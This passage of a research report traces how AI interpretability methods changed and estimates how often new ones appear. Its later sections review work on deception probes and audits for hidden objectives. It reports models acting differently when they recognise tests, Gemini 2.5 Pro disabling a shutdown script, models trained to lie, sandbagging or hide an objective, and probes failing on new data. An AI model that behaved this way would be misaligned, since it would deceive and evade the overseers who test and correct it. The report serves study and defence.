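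Automation has caused changes of method mainly since 2023. It let researchers generate descriptions for millions of dictionary entries and run separate experiments on hundreds of thousands of neurons, which would have been too much work to do by hand. Unlike the other causes, automation depends on progress in AI itself rather than on discoveries by interpretability researchers.

### Sharkey's two waves

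Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025) gives the fullest account of the changes as responses to failure. It uses the terms of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn called a field's shared concepts, methods and standards for a worthwhile contribution its paradigm, and described a cycle:

1. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers do not yet agree on any theory or body of facts.
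2. During normal science, they use a shared paradigm to solve puzzles. Some results, called anomalies, do not fit.
3. When enough anomalies pile up, the field enters a crisis and people start to question its basic assumptions.
4. In a paradigm shift, most researchers move to a framework that handles the anomalies better, and normal science resumes.

Sharkey argues that interpretability skipped the first phase because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Sharkey counts two smaller paradigms, or "waves", within that one.

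The first wave of interpretability research ran from about 2012 to 2021. Some deep learning researchers doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so finding and documenting some was a contribution. This wave ended in a crisis caused by polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. The second wave began in 2022 with "Toy Models of Superposition", and sparse dictionaries became its main tool.

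By 2025 the second wave had its own anomalies, including feature splitting, mixed results on practical tasks and the lack of an agreed definition of a feature. The theory of superposition also could not explain how features are arranged, only why they share space. elsiejang1, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, gives the example of a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle, with Monday next to Tuesday. Sharkey dates the crisis to early 2025 and calls Google DeepMind's disappointing test of dictionary probes "the straw that broke the camel's back".

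This account fits the move from neurons to dictionaries well. It fits text decoders less well, since they owe at least as much to better language models as to any anomaly. The return to neurons also fits poorly, because a crisis should push a field towards a new framework, but Cammarata went back to the old unit and disputed the anomaly that had discredited it. Sharkey wrote the essay before that happened, and had worked on both dictionaries and parameter decomposition, the method that the essay suggests may start a third wave.

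### How much came from neuroscience

According to Sharkey, interpretability inherited the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that later layers build abstract concepts from simpler ones. It also inherited methods from neuroscientists, who switch off parts of the brain by burning or cooling them and stimulate cells with light, much as interpretability researchers overwrite activations.

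Adam Shai, who also questioned whether parameter decomposition was new, agreed that the field had inherited its framework from neuroscience but thought it was the wrong one. Artificial networks are far easier to experiment on than brains, so Shai took the limited progress with them as weak evidence against the approach. Another reader suggested saying simply that the field "lacks good paradigms". Sharkey replied that current ideas were probably closer to the right framework than Shai believed, and that neuroscience's slow progress was no reason to look for very different ones.

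A reader with a background in neuroscience thought that Sharkey gave that field too much credit. Many of the shared ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers worked more closely together. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, briefly worked in a psychology department. Researchers in nearly every experimental science also turn something up or down to see what happens. Vig and colleagues' version of activation patching supports this objection, because they took it from statistics.

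The order of events is also evidence that interpretability researchers did not simply borrow their methods from neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists began with single selective neurons, then studied patterns across whole populations, and gradually demanded better causal evidence. Research on image networks later followed "a remarkably similar historical path". If researchers had imported the whole framework, they could have skipped the focus on single selective neurons, since neuroscientists already knew about neurons with mixed responses.

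Sharkey similarly blames the first crisis on a failure to import this lesson from neuroscience, but doubts that reading more neuroscience would have saved much time. Perhaps anyone who studies a large network starts with its smallest parts and runs into the same trouble. Sparse coding was clearly imported, but the two fields may have separately learned to move from neurons to directions.

A third objection was that Sharkey left out explainable AI, the broader field that produced saliency maps and many other ways of scoring inputs. The reader who raised it was not surprised that dictionaries failed, because mechanistic methods kept failing in ways that the older literature had already described. On this view, researchers changed tools without learning why the previous ones had failed.

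### Two communities with the same methods

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this neglect to how the field grew. Language researchers began studying the insides of neural networks around 2016. Their first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, was one of the most popular at any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

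Chris Olah's group came from computer vision, where "interpretability" mostly meant saliency maps. Vision then dominated machine learning. At one leading conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers referred to the main vision conference as to any ACL conference. Olah has confirmed that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, at a time of growing scepticism about the maps. This coinage is the best evidence that failed checks contributed to the first change in the table.

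The circuits programme was new in computer vision, but when its researchers turned to transformers in 2021, they entered a field where others already had similar aims and methods. Many who joined them came from outside language research, and often from outside machine learning, because they feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 this community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publication in case it sped up dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know the community existed, and its members seldom cited those researchers' work.

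As a result, old methods could look new. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 work on editing facts, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Later, the community that had defined itself in opposition to saliency maps adopted gradients, which those maps also used, to speed up its search for circuits.

Money and prestige then brought the two groups together. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, gave millions of dollars for mechanistic work. Students wanted to do this work, and established researchers began calling their own work mechanistic.

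Sparse dictionaries are the clearest case of a community effect. Language researchers had published on sparse codes since 2018, but extensive follow-up work came only after Anthropic's results in 2023. Anthropic's prestige probably helped, as did a theory of why neurons were polysemantic and a set of vivid examples, but the historical record does not show how much each contributed. Saphra and Wiegreffe document citations and funding but do not measure how either affected the choice of method. Wiegreffe had taken part in the earlier dispute over attention maps, so their history comes partly from inside one of the two communities.

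### From behaviour to internal representations

Another explanation is that researchers changed their question. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare input scores to behaviourism, the dominant school of academic psychology in the 1950s. Behaviourists explained people's actions in terms of stimulus and response, without referring to mental states. They could not explain how people learn language, solve problems or hold things in working memory, and in the 1960s cognitive scientists began to study mental representations instead.

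In this comparison, large pretrained models caused the change. When a network only sorts photographs, people naturally ask why it gave a particular photograph a particular label. A language model can do thousands of tasks that nobody trained it for individually, so people also want to know what it has learned and how it uses that knowledge. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) add the practical argument that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, which the divide-and-conquer methods of explainable AI do not provide. Their argument appeared about four years after the circuits programme began, so it is better evidence for why the approach appealed to people than for why it started.

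The comparison with psychology fits the details less well. Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps and pictures of what excites a neuron in the same paper in 2013, so researchers did not turn to internals only after the study of behaviour had failed. The modern circuits programme also began with InceptionV1, an ordinary image classifier. Davies and Khakzar themselves say that the two approaches emerged at about the same time and complement each other. Pretrained models help explain why the study of internals grew so much after 2020, but not how it began.

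### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant even if there is no real effect.

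*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux and colleagues published in December 2025, argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem. Method after method has produced plausible explanations of random networks, often years after people began to rely on it:

| Method | Early influential work | Plausible results on random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | 2018 |
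| Probes | 2016 | 2016–2018 |
| Automated circuit searches | 2023 | 2023 |
| Causal abstraction | 2021 | 2025 |
| Sparse dictionaries in language models | 2023 | 2025 |

A few researchers ran this control from the start, including Alain and Bengio, Conmy and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues. It never became routine, even though it takes little computing power.

Méloux and colleagues turn the control into a statistical test. They apply a method to B random networks as well as the trained one, and count the number k that score at least as well:

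p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Dead Salmons* reports three trials with probes, each using 100 random networks. On film reviews, every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none was reliably better than the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were reliably better. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers lowered this to 38%. The model's last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so some findings hold up under this control.

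Correcting for chance would have fixed the salmon study, but it would not fix most interpretability research. The deeper problem, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is on. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so a preference for smaller circuits can't decide between them. Researchers can test them by forcing a neuron to a different value. If the input is 0 and they force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Testing B the same way rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit that contains both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will rule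 out the wrong explanations.

If this diagnosis is right, a new method can inherit the old problem, which would help explain why methods keep changing. Méloux and colleagues point out that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting the size of probes, were standard statistical remedies that researchers adopted one method at a time. This seems to weaken the more optimistic view that each failure was specific to one method and that better methods will fix it.

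Saliency maps lost support after they failed on random networks, but researchers still use probes, circuits and causal abstraction, which also failed. Such failures therefore do not explain which methods lost support. Google DeepMind turned away from dictionaries because they performed poorly on practical tasks.

### Google DeepMind changes its aim

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives three reasons: more capable models had made new questions testable, ambitious work by the team and others had made disappointing progress, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long written reasoning and agents acting in complex environments. Nanda presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot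 To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team now starts with a safety problem and picks a "proxy task", a measurable test on today's models that should track progress on that problem. It then tries the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. It develops a new method only if these fail.

The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse dictionaries did no better than this simple technique, which was more than two years old.

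In another case, the team did not need to examine activations to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied.

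These examples show a change of aim rather than tool, so the table of causes has no row for it, but the new aim affected how the team judged its tools. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately dictionaries reconstruct activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it learned far more from practical tasks. The team also admits to a bias, shared with other interpretability researchers, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. This is unusually direct testimony that a community's habits influence its choice of methods.

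One critic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems, went further and blamed a "genius worship culture" for keeping the ambitious approach dominant for years. Another defended undirected research, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

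*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns that practical tests will select the wrong methods. Interpretability takes extra work but must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the techniques that score well on a metric will survive rather than those that produce understanding. The danger is smaller when the task requires understanding, as in the exercise where investigators had to discover a model's hidden goal.

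## How many new methods there have been

Failed checks, borrowed ideas and better tools can all lead to further changes of method. Forecasts of the next change depend on how often new methods have appeared, and estimates of that rate vary greatly depending on what counts as new.

### Counts of papers

Going by what researchers say about their own work, new methods appear several times a week. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explaining AI models, from six machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. In 77% of them, or about 475 papers, the main contribution was supposedly a new method. (The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%.)

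Few of these methods can have started a new family. Of the papers, 74% compared their work with existing methods rather than claiming an approach unlike any of them, so at most about a quarter claimed a complete break. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners which methods they had used in a recent project. About 24 had used input scores, and together they named 16 techniques from that family.

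Influential papers seem to propose new methods less often. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) traced citations among 185,384 papers, starting from two leading conferences on language processing. These conferences had 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in 2023. Of the 50 most cited, 26% proposed a new method and 40% were mainly analyses. The two studies cover different conferences and define the subject differently, so the gap between 77% and 26% is only suggestive.

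Searching for the field's name doesn't give a usable count either, because many researchers study the subject without using the term. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a large database of research papers, found only 24. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) covers 138 studies of a single method family, mostly from 2024 to 2026.

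### A ledger of twelve candidates

These studies count papers, not families of methods, so the list below is a new count made for this report. Each family's ancestor is the earliest clear use found of the same basic idea, whether in another field or in older work on small neural networks. A method counts as widely adopted once several independent groups were using it. The adoption dates are judgements and could be off by a year or two.

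| Candidate | Earliest clear ancestor | First use on modern networks | Wide adoption | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and examples of what excites a neuron | 1959, neuroscience | 2009 | 2015 | Revived, with text instead of pictures |
| Input scores | 1974, economics | 2010 | 2017 | Common in applied work |
| Probes | Early 2000s, neuroscience | 2015 | 2017 | Monitoring of commercial models |
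| Local surrogate models | 1995, small neural networks | 2016 | 2017 | Common in applied work |
| Concept directions | 2013, word vectors | 2017 | 2023 | Steering and safety tests |
| Causal interventions | 1990s, statistics | 2017–2020 | 2022 | Standard check on other methods |
| Weight-level circuits | 1986, small neural networks | 2020 | 2022 | Active, mostly on smaller models |
| Lenses | None found | 2020 | 2023 | Active, with several new versions |
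| Sparse dictionaries | 1996, neuroscience | 2018 | 2023 | Active but disputed |
| Replacement-model graphs | 1996, through sparse dictionaries | 2024 | 2025 | Active, with free software |
| Text decoders | None found | 2024 | Too early to say | Audits of new models |
| Parameter decomposition | None found | 2025 | Too early to say | Language models of up to 67 million parameters |

Some of these precursors are closer to the later methods than others. The 1974 formula for sharing costs is the same as integrated gradients, but it is a precursor of only that one variant of input score. The precursor of probes is neuroscientists' work training classifiers to tell from a brain scan what a person was looking at. Local surrogate models such as LIME approximate a network's behavior around one input, roughly as Craven and Shavlik's 1995 decision trees approximated a whole network.

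Weight-level circuit analysis resembles its ancestor even more closely. Bau recounts that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams examined the weights of a network that distinguished symmetric rows of pixels from asymmetric ones. They concluded that it had learned a correct algorithm, which they could follow. Olah and colleagues had the same aim in 2020, with a far larger network.

### Seven families

Grouping the candidates by what they study, what they do to it and how researchers judge success leaves seven families:

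- pictures and examples of what excites a neuron
- input scores, including local surrogate models
- probes and concept directions
- causal interventions and circuits
- sparse dictionaries
- decomposed computations, which covers replacement-model graphs and parameter decomposition
- lenses and text decoders

The return to single neurons in 2026 does not count as an eighth new method, because it combines better tools with older ways of labelling and removing neurons.

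Several of these groupings are open to dispute. Probes and concept directions overlapped early on. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers first steered a model with a trained probe in 2018, five years before steering became popular. But the two might still seem like separate inventions, since researchers use probes to read a concept and directions to change a model's behaviour.

It is harder to decide whether lenses and text decoders are one kind of method or two. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, an early text decoder, as an extension of the logit lens that uses a language model to translate the activation into words, which is a reason to count them together. A reason to count them separately is that researchers judge a natural language autoencoder partly by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from its descriptions, and no lens has to pass that test.

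The Jacobian lens could belong to any of three groups. It uses gradients, as saliency maps do, but it isn't an input score because it scores words the model might output, not parts of the input. Barez and colleagues consider it a different approach from earlier lenses, partly because its directions are also useful for steering. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced it, calls it "a principled refinement of the logit lens". That description fits better under the rule used here, because both lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of words and succeed if the list matches what the model is known to be computing. The Jacobian lens is therefore a variant, as is the tuned lens, and neither adds to the count.

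Saphra and Wiegreffe go further and treat the logit lens as a kind of probe whose design follows the model's own processing. If they are right, the ledger has six families. The argument for keeping it as a separate family is that a probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, while the logit lens needs no labels or training.

### Four main tools

Only four of the seven families have been the main tool of a large part of the field: input scores in image research until about 2020, probes in language research from 2016 to 2019, causal interventions and circuits from 2020, and sparse dictionaries from 2023. Pictures of what excites a neuron were prominent in the 2010s, but saliency maps dominated computer vision at the time. Dictionaries have become less dominant since 2025, but no single family has replaced them.

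In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe a different set of four stages. They place attention maps between probes and a final stage that includes both circuits and sparse dictionaries. In the ledger, attention maps would be a type of input score, because people used them to rank the words of a text.

The count also depends on whose main tool is being counted. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 71% of users had worked with input scores and 12% with mechanistic methods. For users who mainly use input scores, there may have been no turnover. Popularity may not reflect quality, since about 47% of users said they had chosen a method partly because it was popular, compared with 29% who cited rigorous research behind it.

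### Two families without a clear ancestor

Excluding borrowed and revived ideas leaves two of the seven families. Sparse dictionaries were a new method for the field, but they are excluded because their central idea dates from 1996. Barez and colleagues list further work on that idea from 2000, 2006 and 2011.

The family of lenses and text decoders stays in the count of those without an ancestor. Decomposed computations also stay, but only because of parameter decomposition, since replacement-model graphs descend from dictionaries. Parameter decomposition borrows from matrix factorisation, the long-standing practice of writing a table of numbers as a sum of simpler ones, but its test of removing unneeded parts in any combination is new. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* points out that neuroscientists have not settled on a similar method, and suggests that this is because the strength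 of a biological connection is hard to measure. Someone who regards parameter decomposition as a form of matrix factorisation would count only one family without an ancestor.

Even two may be too many, because earlier versions of a method are easy to miss. *interpreting GPT* reported in 2020 that its author had not seen the logit lens observation made elsewhere, but this is weak evidence that nobody had made it. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints from language researchers about newcomers who presented old tools as new. One of these researchers joked in 2023 about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

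### Decades to arrive, years to spread

Nine candidates have both an ancestor and an adoption date. The delay between the two ranges from about 10 years for concept directions to 56 years for pictures of what excites a neuron. The median is 29 years, close to the 27 years for sparse dictionaries.

The second stage, from an idea's first application to modern networks to its wide adoption, was much shorter. It took one to seven years, with a median of two and a half. These figures include lenses and use 2020 as the starting date for causal interventions. Much of the longer delay before that stage was a wait for networks worth studying. For example, nobody could have applied sparse coding to a large language model in 1996, because none existed.

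If the pattern holds, the main tool of 2029 has probably already been published, either in a recent interpretability paper or in another field. But these figures include only the ideas that caught on. Many equally old ideas must never have become popular, so we can't use an idea's age to predict whether it will catch on.

### From counts to rates

To turn a count into a forecast, suppose that new methods arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The rate is unknown, and n arrivals in T years provide limited evidence about it. Bayesian statisticians start with a range of plausible rates, called a prior, and update it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone with no other information. It gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. After the update, the weights are proportional to

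λ^(n − ½) × e^(−λT)

and the average rate is (n + ½)/T. For a known rate, the chance of no arrivals in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the weighted rates gives (T/(T + t))^(n + ½), so

chance of at least one arrival = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(n + ½)

The ledger lists seven families over about 17 years, from 2009 to 2026. This gives a chance of 1 − (17/20)^7.5, or about 70%, that at least one new family will appear in the next three years.

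| What counts | n | Average rate | Chance within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate in the ledger | 12 | One every 1.4 years | 51% | 87% | Over 99% |
| Method families | 7 | One every 2.3 years | 35% | 70% | 97% |
| Families that became a main tool | 4 | One every 3.8 years | 23% | 52% | 88% |
| Families without a clear ancestor | 2 | One every 6.8 years | 13% | 33% | 69% |

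The chance of a new method within three years ranges from 33% to 87%, depending on what counts as new. It may be true both that interpretability gets a new method every year or two and that truly new ideas are rare, so a forecast has to specify what it counts as new.

### How far to trust the rates

The rates are much less certain than a single percentage suggests because they are based on so few events. With two events in 17 years, there is a 90% probability that the true rate lies between one every 30 years and one every three. The chance of another event within three years is about 10% at the low end of that range and 62% at the high end. For the seven families, the range is one every 4.7 years to one every 1.4 years.

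**Choice of start year.** The count starts in 2009 because the first family appeared that year, so it is certain to include at least one. Leaving that family out lowers the estimated chance of a new family within three years from 70% to 65%. AlexNet's success in 2012 gave many more researchers a reason to look inside networks, so one could reasonably count main tools from 2013 instead. That would give four in 13 years and raise the estimated chance of a new main tool within three years from 52% to 61%.

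Barez and colleagues also survey three families of methods that the ledger omits because they don't show what an existing network represents or computes. The first traces a model's output to the examples it was trained on, the second measures how similar the activations of two networks are, and the third forces a network to calculate with concepts that people have chosen in advance. Including them would bring the total to ten families and the three-year chance to 82%.

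**Forgotten methods.** The ledger could easily be missing a method that attracted a few dozen papers in 2012 and then died out, because it relies heavily on surveys and histories from 2024 to 2026, and researchers tend to cite recent work. Mosbach and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Singh and colleagues that most of the papers cited in language research were less than five years old. Such omissions would make the count of all families too low but would hardly affect the count of main tools, which are hard to forget.

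A main tool is easier to identify in hindsight than at the time. In 2019 an observer might have named attention maps, and few would have expected much from a blog post about GPT-2 published the following year. A new family of methods could therefore appear within three years, as the formula predicts, without anybody recognising its importance until later.

**Recent entries.** Critics have had little time to test the newest methods. Saliency maps had been popular for about five years when Adebayo and colleagues published their checks, and sparse dictionaries for about two when simpler methods began to beat them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their text decoder only in May 2026. Barez and colleagues already report a serious problem with text decoders: many seem to reconstruct the model's input and guess an explanation from it. If decomposed computations failed, the number of families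 would fall to six and the number without an ancestor to one. The three-year chances would then be 65% and 22%.

The formula assumes that new families appear independently and at a constant rate. Three of the seven families first appeared between 2009 and 2017 and four between 2018 and 2026, so the rate has not clearly increased, even though the number of papers grew quickly. But the families may not appear independently. The faults of sparse dictionaries prompted researchers to try several alternatives between 2024 and 2026. If new methods come in bursts like this, the gaps between bursts are longer than the formula implies, and the chance of at least one new family in a given three years is lower than the table shows.

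## Forecasting progress on high-level concepts

If the past rate holds, there is about a 70% chance that a new method family will arrive within three years. But most of the seven families so far have worked best on edges, words and short factual answers, so a new one may not help people tell whether a model is lying. A forecast for high-level concepts also needs an estimate of how often new families help with them, and that estimate depends on what counts as finding such a concept.

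### Four levels of evidence

In rising order of difficulty, a method can provide:

1. **Detection on familiar data.** It separates examples of the concept from other examples when both come from the same source as its training data.
2. **Detection on new data.** It still does so when the wording, the topic or the kind of behaviour changes.
3. **Evidence of use.** Changing the representation changes the model's behaviour as the concept predicts.
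4. **Evidence of absence.** When the method finds nothing, the concept is very probably not there.

A method can skip a level. For example, if researchers subtract a direction for test awareness and the model behaves differently, they have evidence that the model uses it, even if they never checked whether the direction detects test awareness elsewhere.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the purpose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. Moderate accuracy on new data would satisfy the weak hope, but the strong hope requires evidence that a belief is absent.

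Suppose a detector catches all of 59 independent, verified lies. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So 59 examples without a miss are enough to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, but only for lies of the kind tested.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, by which they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some goal. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be responding by reflex, like an opossum playing dead, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may only be playing a role. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false answer is honest.

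### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on very simple material could detect strategic deception by Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and Cooney and colleagues describe the method:

1. Take a simple factual statement and present it as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
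2. Ignore the last five tokens. The statement then breaks off at something like "The blue whale is the", before the probe can learn whether it is true.
3. Train a logistic regression on one layer's activations to tell which instruction the model received.
4. Score a new reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens, and raise an alarm above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed.

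The probe worked well in much richer scenarios, including one where a model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on a safety test (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report an AUC above 0.96 on such datasets; guessing would score 0.5.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at the 1% threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using single-token scores instead of each answer's average score. With the threshold set as the method describes, the share caught on the role-play dataset fell to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

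Several groups have since tried similar probes under harder conditions. Natarajan and colleagues ran the original design on ten deception datasets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and applied it to insider trading and sandbagging. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie and compared them with models that were only told to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) put true and false answers after the same instruction, such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", so that the instruction no longer indicated which answers were false.

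| Test | AUC in the easier condition | AUC in the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | At least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, after training on the same dataset | 0.689 on average for the original probe |
| Yoo and Skapars | 0.869 to 0.950 after training on the same dataset | 0.606 to 0.874 after training on role-play |
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.91 on models told to lie | 0.75 on models trained to lie |
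| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.862 with different instructions | 0.438 with the same instruction |

Detection is therefore close to solved on familiar data but not on new data. In practice, performance can drop more than the AUC does. At a fixed threshold, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 on the models trained to lie, which is barely better than guessing. The probe also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues merely told a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so training doesn't fully explain the drop.

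Yoo and Skapars found that the information was still in the activations, but their probe had used the wrong direction. They split the activations into 100 components and used labelled examples from the new dataset to search for the few that transferred best. On one insider-trading dataset, this raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.929. When a language model instead chose components from their descriptions, without the new labels, the AUC was 0.881. On sandbagging, the language model's choices raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.662.

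One of the wrong directions seems to represent obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers that followed the rule as more truthful, and the exception failed other tests. This makes sense given how researchers train such probes, because a model that has learned to be honest usually disobeys its training when it lies.

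In other cases the probe errs because of the words themselves. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies by four open models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The reply "I do not know the answer" may be a lie or the truth, depending only on whether the model can answer. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this part, meaning that it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

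Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure the model's knowledge directly. They contrasted questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details of real places, and followed both with the same scripted denial. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. But at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared detected half the lies on any model.

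There has been some progress. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that all their detectors caught instructed lies more reliably in more capable models. von Klinski and colleagues improved an older probe by adding training questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. When true and false answers followed the same instruction, the new probe's AUC was 0.976, compared with 0.885 for its closest predecessor. It also scored perfectly on three tests for shortcuts, but they had chosen its training data to remove those shortcuts. Other shortcuts must exist, because a different probe on Gemma 4 scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 on the role-play answers.

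On the models trained to lie, a language model that only read their written reasoning outperformed the best probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.65. The comparison favours the language model, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning. A model that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning would be a fairer test for probes, but it would be hard to verify that it was lying.

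### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers use deception probes to look for a concept they have named in advance. Auditing a model is harder when the auditor doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Marks and colleagues tested this task in Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which competing teams examined a model with a secretly trained goal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired the goal. It first trained on documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 preferences of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but one was against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. It also acted on preferences left out of that training, which is good evidence that it had learned a general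 goal rather than a list of habits.

Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But four teams and one model are too few to show how much those tools helped, especially since the three successful teams could also search the training data.

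Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Agents succeeded with a sparse dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the invented paper. The first dictionary may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training both a dictionary and a text decoder on general text only. Their dictionary had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models, and it did not reliably help.

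The text decoder did help. Its success rate was 12 to 15% without training data, but it worked only when it read a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of a decoder for a later layer included individual preferences but never the idea that connects them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Results on one model may also be a poor guide to others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

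| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many beginnings that the target's answers must start with | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

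The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped on the easiest group of models, where five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because it often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

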